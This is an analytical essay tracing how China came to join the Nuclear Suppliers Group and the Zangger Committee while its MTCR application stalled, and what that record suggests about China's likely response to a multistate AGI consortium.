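# Why China joined some Western export control clubs and not others, and what this implies for an AGI consortium

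## What the export control regimes are and where China stands in each

An export control regime is an informal group of states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and guidelines for exporting them. Each state applies these through its own law. Four such groups cover most of the technology that goes into modern weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear exports, the Australia Group chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments, mostly Western, founded all four between the 1970s and the 1990s. An older body, the Zangger Committee, does related work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

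China's dealings with these groups follow no obvious pattern. It joined the NSG in 2004 and applied in the same year to the MTCR, which has yet to admit it. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It has founded no rival to any of the regimes, though its complaints about export controls could justify one. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 against the "undue restrictions" that export controls place on developing countries. Predicting from this record how China would respond to a new technology club requires first explaining why it joined the NSG, applied to the MTCR and never founded a rival.

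### How a regime works

Members agree on a control list, which names the items whose export needs a licence. The entries are technical and narrow. When participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group consider a new dual-use entry, they ask whether proliferators have sought the item and whether controlling it would be feasible and useful. Members also agree on guidelines for judging applications, some of them strict. Governments in the MTCR apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, whatever the buyer's purpose, and they have agreed never to export the factories that make such systems.

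National governments issue export licences, not the regime. In 2023, members of the Australia Group agreed to add the chemical dipropylamine to their list of chemical weapons precursors, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*. Each government then had to put the new entry into its own regulations. A Japanese firm that wants to sell dipropylamine abroad, for example, applies to the Japanese authorities. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials weigh the stated end use, the buyer's history, the role of any middlemen and the quality of export controls in the receiving country. They refuse the licence if they judge that the chemical is meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

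When a government refuses an export licence, it notifies the other members. Under the "no undercut" policy, none of them may then license an essentially identical sale (here, the same chemical to the same buyer) without first consulting the government that refused. This removes much of the commercial temptation to take business that a more cautious member has turned down, though the second government can still approve the sale after consulting.

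Catch-all clauses cover goods that are not on any control list. An exporter must seek authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it may end up in a weapons programme, and must alert the authorities if it knows of this risk itself. MTCR members agreed to make such clauses mandatory for themselves in 2003, and the NSG adopted its own in 2004.

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty, and their rules have no legal force between states. The MTCR has no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification, and members with doubts about one another discuss them bilaterally. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) makes the decision to transfer or deny an item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". The regimes' lists matter mainly because so many governments use them. The EU bases its common dual-use rules on them, and many non-members use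 them as their main reference. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, which gives non-members another reason to use an existing list. The regimes encourage non-members to apply their guidelines and lists, a practice they call adherence.

Membership is harder to get. All four regimes work by consensus, so any one member can block a list change or the admission of a new state, as Russia has recently blocked new list entries. According to the Australia Group's *Membership*, existing members scrutinise a candidate's laws and policy, may raise problems with it bilaterally, and make no exceptions to the criteria. In the MTCR, according to the MTCR's *Membership*, teams from four member states visit the candidate's capital, and members consider whether it has enacted export controls and enforces them effectively.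 There is no observer category for candidates waiting to join.

A single member's objection can block even a well-supported candidate. Italy vetoed India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, and India joined the following June after what the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* calls a "deal" with Italy. A long wait to join a regime is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the quality of the applicant's export controls.

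### The five groups and their Cold War predecessor

The Zangger Committee dates from 1971, the year after the NPT came into force. Article III.2 of the treaty forbids its parties to supply specially designed nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material comes under safeguards, the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article does not define the equipment, so the committee, named after its first chairman, Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the inspection requirement. The committee has 39 members, including China and the other four nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises.

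The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a state could turn technology supplied for peaceful purposes into a bomb. Seven suppliers began meeting in London: Canada, France, West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Soviet Union thus took part from the start, whereas the MTCR began as a Western project and let Russia in later. The NSG dates its founding to 1975, while Brockmann and Héau give 1974. It published its first guidelines in 1978 and hardly met again until 1991. In 1992 it added a dual-use list, after Iraq had built much of a secret weapons programme from goods that the original list did not cover. The NSG's *Participants* lists 48 governments.

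Iraq also prompted the creation of the Australia Group. In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with their own controls, but these differed, and buyers soon looked for the gaps. Australia proposed a meeting, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Members extended the controls to biological agents in the early 1990s. The group now consists of 42 countries and the EU, and Russia is not a member.

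The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, after four years of talks about the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In 1992 the members widened its purpose to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Its control list covers complete rockets, cruise missiles and large drones, as well as engines, guidance equipment and propellants. It has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995, and India, which joined in 2016.

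The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to restrict technology exports to communist states, including China, from 1949 until March 1994. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* gives a start date of 1950 and reports that CoCom had 17 members at the end, with a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom. Its founders declared it established in December 1995 and adopted its working text in July 1996, so sources differ on its founding year. Its stated purpose is different from CoCom's. Members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology anywhere, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that the arrangement does not target any region or group of states. Its scope is the broadest of the four regimes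 and the closest to ordinary commerce. In 2025 its members revised controls on lasers of the kind that car makers use and dropped controls on underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement lists 42 participating states, including Russia and India but not China.

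### China's position in each

China has joined both nuclear groups. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) reports that China became a full member of the Zangger Committee in October 1997 and joined the NSG in June 2004.

Accounts conflict on whether China applied to join the other three groups. SIPRI states in a 2026 paper that China applied to the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s, and it treats all three applications as pending. The Chinese government wrote in its December 2021 white paper, which appears in China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021), that it "officially applied" to the MTCR in 2004, but it mentioned only rounds of dialogue and consultation with the other two. In the arms control white paper of November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote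 that China "maintains contacts" with all three and did not mention any application.

The Wassenaar chair's statement refers to "current membership applications" without naming the applicants, so it does not show whether China applied. The accounts would be consistent if China approached Wassenaar and the Australia Group informally and SIPRI counted those approaches as applications. In the Australia Group, an expression of interest comes well before the formal application. Until a primary document shows otherwise, only China's application to the MTCR is confirmed.

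| Group | China's status | Dates and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Member | Since October 1997 |
| NSG | Member | Since 2004 |
| MTCR | Applicant | Applied in 2004; five rounds of dialogue by December 2021 |
| Australia Group | Dialogue partner | Six rounds of consultation by December 2021; SIPRI also counts a pending application |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Dialogue partner | Five rounds of dialogue by December 2021; SIPRI also counts a pending application |

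Sources also disagree on whether China adheres to the MTCR. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* lists China as a voluntary adherent since 2004. But the MTCR introduced a formal procedure for adherents in 2014, and its own list includes only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. The Chinese government says it "referred to" the MTCR guidelines and control list when it wrote its missile export rules. That amounts to informal adherence at most, and it leaves China free to decide how closely to follow later changes.

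India joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and is still trying to join the NSG. China is in the NSG but not the other three. Neither friendliness to the West nor general good conduct can explain this difference alone, so membership must also depend on the particular club.

### Three kinds of club

In one type of technology control club, the restraint regime, members limit their own exports to third parties. The MTCR is a strict example. Its guidelines apply equally to sales to members and outsiders, and members have affirmed that membership doesn't entitle a country to anyone else's technology. A new member must be cautious about what it exports, and in return it gets information and a vote.

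A denial regime is a club whose members withhold technology from a particular rival, as CoCom's did. The distinction between restraint and denial can be unclear, because a government using a neutral list may still refuse licences mostly to one country.

A capability-pooling club is one whose members build or share a technology and keep its benefits for themselves. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has moved in this direction by easing export controls among its members while keeping them for other countries. In 2024 the Australian Government said the three had agreed to amend their rules so that defence technology could pass among them without licences, and that this would give them "a genuine capability development edge".

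An AGI consortium would be a joint project by several states to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work. If its members shared computing power, researchers and the finished system among themselves, it would be a capability-pooling club, closer to AUKUS than to the NSG. If they also agreed to keep advanced chips from China, as the United States has tried to do with its own export controls, it would be a denial regime as well.

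Four views of China's record bear on how it would respond to an AGI consortium. The first is that a group governing a valuable trade gives outsiders a reason to accept its rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for China. Defenders of China's exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime argue instead that a country should be admitted only after its exports have demonstrably changed. A third view is that a regime's rules can spread beyond its members, since governments can write its lists into their own law, and China has done much of this from outside. The most sceptical view is that the clubs serve to contain countries outside them, and that the Wassenaar Arrangement continues CoCom's work against China under more neutral language.

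## The case that a closed club can draw China in, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Officials and analysts who favour engagement treat China's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model. They argue that a closed club can turn China from a critic into a member if China shares at least part of the club's purpose and wants the benefits of joining. Both conditions seemed to hold in the nuclear case. China did not want more nuclear-armed neighbours, and it wanted foreign reactors and a say in the rules of the nuclear trade. Over about twenty years it went from rejecting nuclear export controls to copying the group's lists into its own regulations, and in January 2004 it applied to join.

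### From rejection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Robert Einhorn, then a senior State Department official for nonproliferation, told Congress in February 1998 that in the 1960s China had openly favoured more countries acquiring the bomb, which it saw as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers" (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*). *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (Xu, 2019) reports that after China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971, it repeatedly called for the rejection of arms control efforts that Washington and Moscow dominated. The NSG, which both superpowers helped to found a few years later, fitted that description. Even after joining one supplier group, the Chinese government still objected in its 2021 white paper to the use of export control groups for "discrimination and exclusion".

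Policy began to shift with the economic reforms of the late 1970s. China planned to buy foreign reactors with a total capacity of 10,000 megawatts by 2000, which observers at the time valued at $10–20 billion. It applied to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1983 and became a member on 1 January 1984, while it was negotiating with the United States over nuclear trade and still opposed the NPT. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007), a history written for Congress, treats China's decision to join as a response to American concerns about proliferation. In September 1984 China's minister of nuclear industry promised that China would ask its customers to accept IAEA safeguards. This became one of three principles for Chinese nuclear exports, along with peaceful use and no transfer to a third country without China's consent.

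China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992. Xu gives the year as 1991, probably counting from the decision to join. The treaty recognises countries as nuclear-weapon states only if they tested a device before 1967. China had, so it could join without giving up its arsenal. It also agreed not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

### The bargain over American nuclear technology

The main commercial incentive was an agreement with the United States, which American companies needed before they could sell reactors or fuel to China. The two governments negotiated it from 1981 and signed it on 23 July 1985. Congress approved it that December, but barred exports until the president certified, in effect, that China was not helping any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made that certification. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress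 suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded further assurances. President Clinton later told Congress that the agreement had stalled because of contacts between Chinese entities and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

In 1994 American officials suggested to China that the agreement might take effect if China took certain steps, and serious talks began the following spring. One step was to join a multilateral export control group, according to *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf 2004), the prepared testimony of John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation. The Americans offered a choice between the NSG and the Zangger Committee, and China chose the committee. China was supplying a reactor to Pakistan, and since 1992 the NSG has required full-scope safeguards, meaning that a non-nuclear-weapon state buying from a member must open all its nuclear facilities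 to IAEA inspection. Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, and the Zangger Committee does not require them.

China therefore passed over the NSG in 1995, when American nuclear technology was on offer, because a less demanding membership was enough to get it. It did accept a good deal else. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xu, and Kan and Holt between them give this sequence:

| Date | What China did |
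|---|---|
| May 1996 | Pledged not to assist any nuclear facility outside IAEA safeguards |
| May 1997 | Issued a government circular applying the pledge to exports of materials, equipment and technology |
| September 1997 | Issued nuclear export regulations, with a licensing system and a control list |
| October 1997 | Joined the Zangger Committee and promised the United States in writing to begin no new nuclear projects in Iran |
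| June 1998 | Issued regulations on nuclear dual-use items |
| 2001 | Issued rules on technology exports and made illegal trade in radioactive substances a crime |

The 1996 pledge followed a dispute. A subsidiary of China's state nuclear company had reportedly sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which can be used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. Washington suspended Export-Import Bank loans for business with China until the two governments settled the matter in May.

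According to Wolf's testimony, the Americans wanted China to publish a dual-use list before the October 1997 summit, but Chinese officials said drafting one would take too long. An American negotiator offered them the NSG's list, which the IAEA had already translated into Chinese. The officials replied that they could not slavishly copy what others had done. The entries in the list China published the following spring matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

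In July 1997, 62 members of Congress urged Clinton not to sign the certification, while American firms lobbied for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. Clinton signed it on 12 January 1998. Congress let the review period end on 18 March without blocking the agreement, more than twelve years after it had formally entered into force.

Certification made China eligible for American nuclear exports but did not guarantee them. Officials would decide each licence separately, and Einhorn told Congress that they could refuse new licences or revoke old ones if China broke its promises. He saw this as the arrangement's main attraction, because it would give China a continuing reason to comply. Trade grew slowly. By April 2000 the Department of Energy had reportedly held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because the two governments disagreed over how China should promise not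 to pass the technology on. The governments settled this in September 2003, after three years of talks. The U.S. State Department (2003) expected the first exchange of assurances to cover a joint reactor project between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reports that the United States granted 20 export licences for nuclear goods between August 1998 and June 2004. Some were minor, such as one from February 2000 for tantalite ore.

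Future reactor sales to China were the larger prize. When Vice President Dick Cheney visited Beijing in April 2004, he discussed Chinese plans for 24 to 30 reactors by 2020, at about $1.5 billion each. The total would be $36 billion to $45 billion, though Zaborsky gives up to $35 billion for 30. The programme would raise the nuclear share of China's electricity from 1–2 per cent in 2003 to 4–5 per cent. Westinghouse bid for four of the reactors in February 2005, with a preliminary commitment of up to $5 billion in support from the Export-Import Bank, and won a contract worth an estimated $8 billion in July 2007. Westinghouse won because of its terms for transferring technology, according to Chinese and foreign sources cited by Kan and Holt.

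The prospect of American trade accounts well for the steps China took from 1996 to 1998, which the United States had made a condition of that trade. It can be only part of the reason China applied to join the NSG in 2004, and how large a part is harder to say. Zaborsky considered the desire for lucrative deals a powerful motive, and reported that senior State Department officials tied continued nuclear cooperation to China's export record and its NSG membership. But the nuclear cooperation agreement had been operating for almost six years when China applied, and China could also buy technology elsewhere. Einhorn warned in 1998 that China had already arranged to buy reactors from France, Russia and Canada, and might leave American firms out of its plans if Congress delayed.

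### The application and the decision at Gothenburg

The NSG courted China for years before China applied. It included China in its annual outreach to non-members after 1997, and by the spring of 2002 Chinese officials had indicated informally that they might be interested in joining and had asked how the group treated contracts that a country had signed before becoming a member. Under the NSG's "grandfather clause" a new member may complete such contracts, which removed the obstacle of 1995 for deals that China had already made. At their 2003 meeting in Busan, South Korea, the members agreed by consensus to pursue China's membership over the following year. The NSG was closed in the sense that China had to satisfy the members before they would admit it, but the United States had proposed membership nine years earlier and the group had since sought it as well.

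China applied to join the NSG on 26 January 2004 and wrote to the head of the IAEA the same day that it would follow the group's guidelines "once admitted into NSG". It also told the group that it intended to make full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear supply, by government decree if legislation took too long. This is perhaps the best evidence that a club can change what a country accepts. China had already copied the NSG's lists as a non-member, but it had not adopted this rule, the one most likely to lose it customers, and it offered to do so as part of seeking membership. In 2006, two years after admission, it revised its nuclear export regulations to include the rule. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) presents the change as a consequence of joining and adds that China introduced catch-all controls at the same time.

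The NSG's chairman told members on 22 March that China had taken all the steps needed for them to consider its application. Thirty governments had replied by mid-May, but only nine, including the United States and Russia, had given a plain yes. The delay had little to do with China. Russia was hesitating over Estonia and Lithuania, which had also applied, as had Malta, so 21 EU countries asked to discuss all four applications together at the group's meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden.

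That meeting approved all four on 28 May. They became full members on 10 June, after reaffirming in an exchange of letters with the group that they would follow its rules, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*. This is why some accounts date China's entry to May 2004 and others, including the Chinese government's, to June.

### The House hearing of 18 May 2004

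Ten days before the decision, the US House Committee on International Relations questioned Wolf about the administration's support for China's membership (*Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004). Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology, but welcomed its conversion to nonproliferation if it was sincere. He asked about China's plan to build another power reactor in Pakistan, its cooperation in keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, which it had once helped, and how it might hinder the group's work from inside. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, shared Hyde's distrust but thought membership could be a good test of whether China would behave responsibly. He asked for evidence that Beijing controlled its own nuclear companies.

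Wolf gave several reasons for admitting China. It had adopted nuclear export controls, largely ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran and cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years. Its growing nuclear industry would have to follow the same rules as every other member's. Dozens of governments, not just the United States, could press it when problems arose. Wolf also argued that it was too late to add conditions. Washington had been urging China to join a nuclear export control group since 1995, and his deputy was in Beijing that week for talks on how to enforce export controls. He said that if the United States now also demanded better behaviour on missiles and chemicals, it would gain nothing there and would lose China's cooperation on nuclear exports.

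Wolf admitted that China still needed to do better at detecting risky exports and stopping them at the border, and that the United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese firms as recently as April, mostly over non-nuclear goods. He could answer Hyde's worry that China might obstruct the group only by citing China's record in the Zangger Committee and its declared policies. His prepared testimony listed full-scope safeguards among the norms China had adopted, although at that point China had only announced that it intended to require them.

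Wolf denied that American companies' interest in selling reactors to China had influenced the decision. He added that such sales would be good for the American economy and would give Washington a direct say in how China used the technology. He was defending a decision already made, so his denial doesn't settle the matter, but the long record of negotiations supports his claim that nonproliferation was a real aim.

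Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, asked the question on which this view depends: "What does China get out of joining?" Wolf said that China wanted a position in the world that matched its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and that it could continue to cooperate with other members on its civil nuclear programme. He thought the most important benefit would be a place in the "principal rule setter for international trade in nuclear technology". When Ackerman pressed him on China's motives, Wolf said he could not answer for China.

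Ackerman then argued that the United States should demand something in return for admitting China, such as Chinese pressure on Pakistan to tighten its own export controls. Wolf, the official making the case for admission, answered that Ackerman was overrating the leverage of NSG membership. He thought that China wanted a seat, but not enough to agree to whatever the United States asked.

The administration supported China in public throughout, but it was divided internally. An agency report of 13 May, published in China Daily as *US backs China joining nuclear group* (2004), described a "fierce debate" in which Under Secretary of State John Bolton and the Pentagon opposed admission because of the reactors for Pakistan. Zaborsky also reports that they and some influential think tanks were opposed, but he cites a Reuters story from 12 May, so the two accounts may rest on the same reporting.

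### What a seat added

Chinese officials gave reasons for joining on the day China was admitted. Zhang Huazhu, vice-minister of the commission that oversaw China's nuclear exports, said that China's entry made the nonproliferation system more universal and more effective. He added that nonproliferation efforts should not harm the right of developing countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. Liu Jianchao, a foreign ministry spokesman, presented the decision as international recognition of China's role and approval of its efforts, according to China Daily's *China joins nuclear group*. Official statements made for a public occasion are weak evidence of motive, but these match Wolf's guess that standing mattered to Beijing, and neither man mentioned reactors. Scholars disagree about whether trade, pressure or a real change of belief moved China.

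By 2004 China could already follow most of the NSG's rules without belonging to it. The clearest benefit of joining was a vote on what those rules would be. The Gothenburg meeting showed why that vote mattered. President George W. Bush had proposed that members stop selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to countries that did not already have working facilities. Several members feared that this would look like a denial of rights under the NPT. Bush also wanted members to refuse nuclear exports to any country that had not accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that allows the IAEA to carry out more intrusive inspections. Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted the protocol, had reservations about this proposal, and Russia wanted to narrow it. Neither proposal won consensus. A country outside the group would have had to choose afterwards between adopting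 the result and explaining why it had not.

The vote also addressed one of China's long-standing complaints. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that all countries, especially developing ones, should have the right to take part in making export control rules. Joining the NSG gave China that right without giving it to developing countries in general. The other members also stood to gain, because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states could now coordinate their export controls in one group, as Lucas pointed out in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

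A second benefit was information. Other members shared their notices of refused licences and agreed at Gothenburg to share more of what they knew about nuclear procurement around the world. This was useful to a government whose officials often struggled to detect risky sales, although it also exposed Chinese exports to closer questioning.

NSG membership did less to secure China's access to technology. American exports depended on the bilateral agreement and on separate licences, and membership did not protect them when relations worsened. The U.S. Department of Energy later adopted a presumption of denial for new transfers of nuclear technology to China after 1 January 2018, with a few exceptions, even though China was still an NSG member in good standing. Officials justified this by arguing that China might use American nuclear technology to improve its military capabilities, according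 to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China*.

Supporters of this view concede that China's nuclear status made the bargain easier. Zaborsky, who wanted to admit China to the MTCR as well, wrote that its NSG bid had firmer support in Washington partly because China was "already an acknowledged nuclear power". It had tested its first bomb in 1964, and the NSG's demand for full-scope safeguards covers sales to states without nuclear weapons, not China's own facilities. Similarly, Clinton (1998), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, noted that American law did not require IAEA safeguards for cooperation with a nuclear-weapon state, so the two governments arranged visits and exchanges of information instead. Kan and Holt expected the Westinghouse sale to have no direct effect on China's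 weapons programme, since China already had reactors designed to produce weapons material. Joining the NSG restricted which customers China could sell nuclear goods to, but it did not limit how many warheads China could build or open its military plants to inspectors.

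## The case for keeping China out until it qualifies, from the Missile Technology Control Regime

In October 2004, four months after China entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the members of the MTCR met in Seoul and failed to agree on admitting it. The United States led the objectors. American officials, and analysts who agreed with them, held that a club should admit a state only after its exports have changed. Admission is the main thing a club can offer an outsider. If members grant it in return for promises, they have little left to offer for actual changes in exports, and the next applicant will expect the same terms. The new member would also gain a vote on every rule and access to what other members know about illicit buyers, some of whom may be customers of its own companies.

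The MTCR's history gave this view some support. The United States several times backed an applicant only if it gave up its longer-range missiles (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). South Africa also had to end a satellite rocket programme that it could have converted to military use. Argentina dismantled its missile programme in 1990–91 and joined in 1993.

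Washington kept Russia out of the regime in 1994 because of its exports. According to the website Iran Watch, American officials testified that a candidate had to be able to control its exports and had to have stopped the offending conduct. Russia joined the following year. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* reports that a decade later the State Department was still accusing Russian entities of a "continuing pattern" of missile technology exports to Iran and other countries. A government deciding whether to admit a new member could conclude that Washington had let Russia in too early.

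### The threshold and its original targets

The MTCR's founders set its threshold, a 500 kg payload carried 300 km, with nuclear weapons in mind. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kg. The negotiators chose 300 km because it was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where they thought such weapons might be used. Category I, the most tightly restricted part of the control list, covers rockets, cruise missiles and drones that reach both figures, and their major components. Category II covers equipment, materials and technology that could help build them but mostly have other uses, and governments judge these exports case by case.

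A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a seller can advertise one as falling just short of the regime's threshold even though the buyer can easily make it fly farther. In the early 1990s China argued that its M-11 missile, which it had reportedly supplied to Pakistan, could carry 500 kg only 280 km. American experts replied that a slightly lighter payload would let it reach the 300 km threshold. In October 1994 China accepted the American reading, which covered any missile inherently capable of reaching the threshold, whatever range the seller advertised. Critics of China's later application to join the regime saw the dispute as typical of how China interpreted its commitments.

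According to Zaborsky, the MTCR's seven founders saw China, which had intercontinental missiles, as a particular threat and a target of their controls. In the early 1990s China also became a worrying supplier, with customers in Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. It was therefore harder to admit to the MTCR than to the NSG, since foreign rocket technology could make its own missiles more reliable.

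### The application and the two refusals

The MTCR's Polish chairman, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part, and in September 2003 China's foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to him that China was ready to "positively consider" joining. When President Hu Jintao visited Paris in January 2004, France said it supported Chinese entry "at the earliest possible date", according to China Daily's *China seeks non-proliferation group status* (2004).

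Formal talks opened in Paris the next month. Kerr and Boese, in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, date them to 10 February, but China Daily put the first round in January. The delegations compared China's missile control list with the regime's own. A second round, in Beijing in early June, dealt mainly with enforcement.

Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the MTCR during these talks, described them that November in an interview with the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2004), an American research institute. He said the two lists had differed in many places, but technical experts had settled all the differences by June. He also visited the port of Tianjin to see how Chinese customs officers traced containers, and reported to the members that China had an export control system in place. Gatekeepers can cite the corrected list as evidence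 for their approach, since China made the changes while it was still outside and wanted to get in.

Sources disagree about when China formally applied:

| Source | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Joseph | On 3 June 2004 a Chinese spokesman already referred to China's "application" |
| Srivastava | July 2004 |
| Sersale di Cerisano | Mid-September 2004, after the technical talks |
| Zaborsky | No official application yet, in an article for October 2004 |
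| Kan | Only a "willingness" to join, expressed in June 2004 |

*China ready to join MTCR* (Joseph, 2004) is the source of the June remark, and *China's Export Controls: Can Beijing's Actions Match Its Words?* (Srivastava, 2005) is the source of the July date. Kan (2004) wrote *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* for Congress in December and may not have known of the request. Sersale di Cerisano's date is the most credible, because he was chairman when the request would have arrived. The July date may reflect a speech on 20 July in which Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said China was "willing to sign up".

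The 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October, and their public statement did not mention China. A week later an American official said the members had not reached consensus on admitting China because of concerns about its export controls and behaviour, adding, "They're not there yet", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them for missile proliferation. Press reports cited American intelligence officials alleging that Chinese firms had supplied missile technology to Iran earlier that year, while China was negotiating with the MTCR. If those reports were right, the prospect of membership had not stopped the trade.

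In September 2005 the members met in Madrid and decided not to consider China's application. American and British officials interviewed by Srivastava about the decision said that Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress, but that every member agreed China still had to do much more to block sensitive exports. By this account the United States was not alone in objecting, though Srivastava cites no officials from the other governments.

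Sersale di Cerisano suggested instead that members differed over whether they required a country only to have export controls or to have "effective" ones. China could meet the first requirement with its 2002 missile export rules, but its enforcement made the second much harder to meet. Zaborsky reported in SpaceNews in 2005 that China's Ministry of Commerce had seven people to license all dual-use exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and that it never checked where goods had gone after shipment. Srivastava added that China relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales and did not publish how many licences it refused.

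Fear of China's own missiles was another reason for keeping it out. Zaborsky wrote that American officials worried that technology supplied for space rockets would end up in intercontinental missiles. In June 2005 China successfully tested the JL-2, a submarine-launched missile that could reach parts of the United States from waters near the Chinese coast. This objection fits poorly with the argument that China should wait until its exports improved, because better export controls would not have made its own missiles less threatening. A government that objected on these grounds might have kept China out however well China policed its companies.

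The United States still opposed China's application when the members met in Copenhagen in October 2006. The month before, Paula DeSutter, an assistant secretary of state, had told a congressional commission that China's "irregular enforcement" of its own rules gave Washington deep reservations about its intentions. China's record explains American opposition, but the members did not invite eleven other applicants either, including Estonia, Malta and Slovenia, which nobody considered major missile exporters. The regime has admitted only India since 2004.

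### What China hoped to gain

Zaborsky thought the most immediate benefit for China would be a return to launching American satellites. MTCR members dominated the space industry and limited their cooperation with countries that had neither joined the regime nor promised to follow its rules, according to Diamond (1998), in *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime*. A January 1995 agreement allowed China to launch 15 American-built satellites into geosynchronous orbit by the end of 2001. Each launch was worth $40 million to $100 million, so the full quota would have been worth $600 million to $1.5 billion.

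In March 1998 the Clinton administration sent two officials to Beijing to offer China a deal, which a leaked National Security Council memo described. The United States would support China's admission to the MTCR, sign a space cooperation agreement, raise the quota for these launches and issue a blanket waiver of the sanctions that Congress had imposed on satellite launches after the Tiananmen killings. In return, China would have to adopt effective missile export controls, stop selling MTCR-controlled items to any non-member and end all help for Iran's ground-to-ground missiles, including those below the threshold.

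China refused. *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998) quotes an American official who said that China valued the political influence its missile trade brought and had long objected to suppliers' cartels. Chinese officials also complained that the United States sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to anyone it wished while calling similar Chinese sales proliferation.

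The offer soon became hard to repeat. Three Chinese rockets had failed in the mid-1990s and destroyed satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral, which then gave China rocket design information without the required licences. In May 1998 the House of Representatives voted to ban commercial satellite exports to China. The next year, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that useful information given to China's space programme would probably reach its missile programme, since the same ministry and state company ran both. The United States promised in November 2000 to discuss a new launch quota, but missile sanctions in 2001 and 2003 blocked satellite exports again. As of late 2005, Congress had approved no satellite sales to China since 1998.

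This weakened the gatekeepers' bargaining position. They wanted China to change its conduct to earn admission, but MTCR membership could not restore the launches, which depended on American law and Congress. China also hoped to take part in the International Space Station, which Washington could largely prevent. It hoped for full market economy status too, which Washington controlled and which would help Chinese exporters fight American anti-dumping cases.

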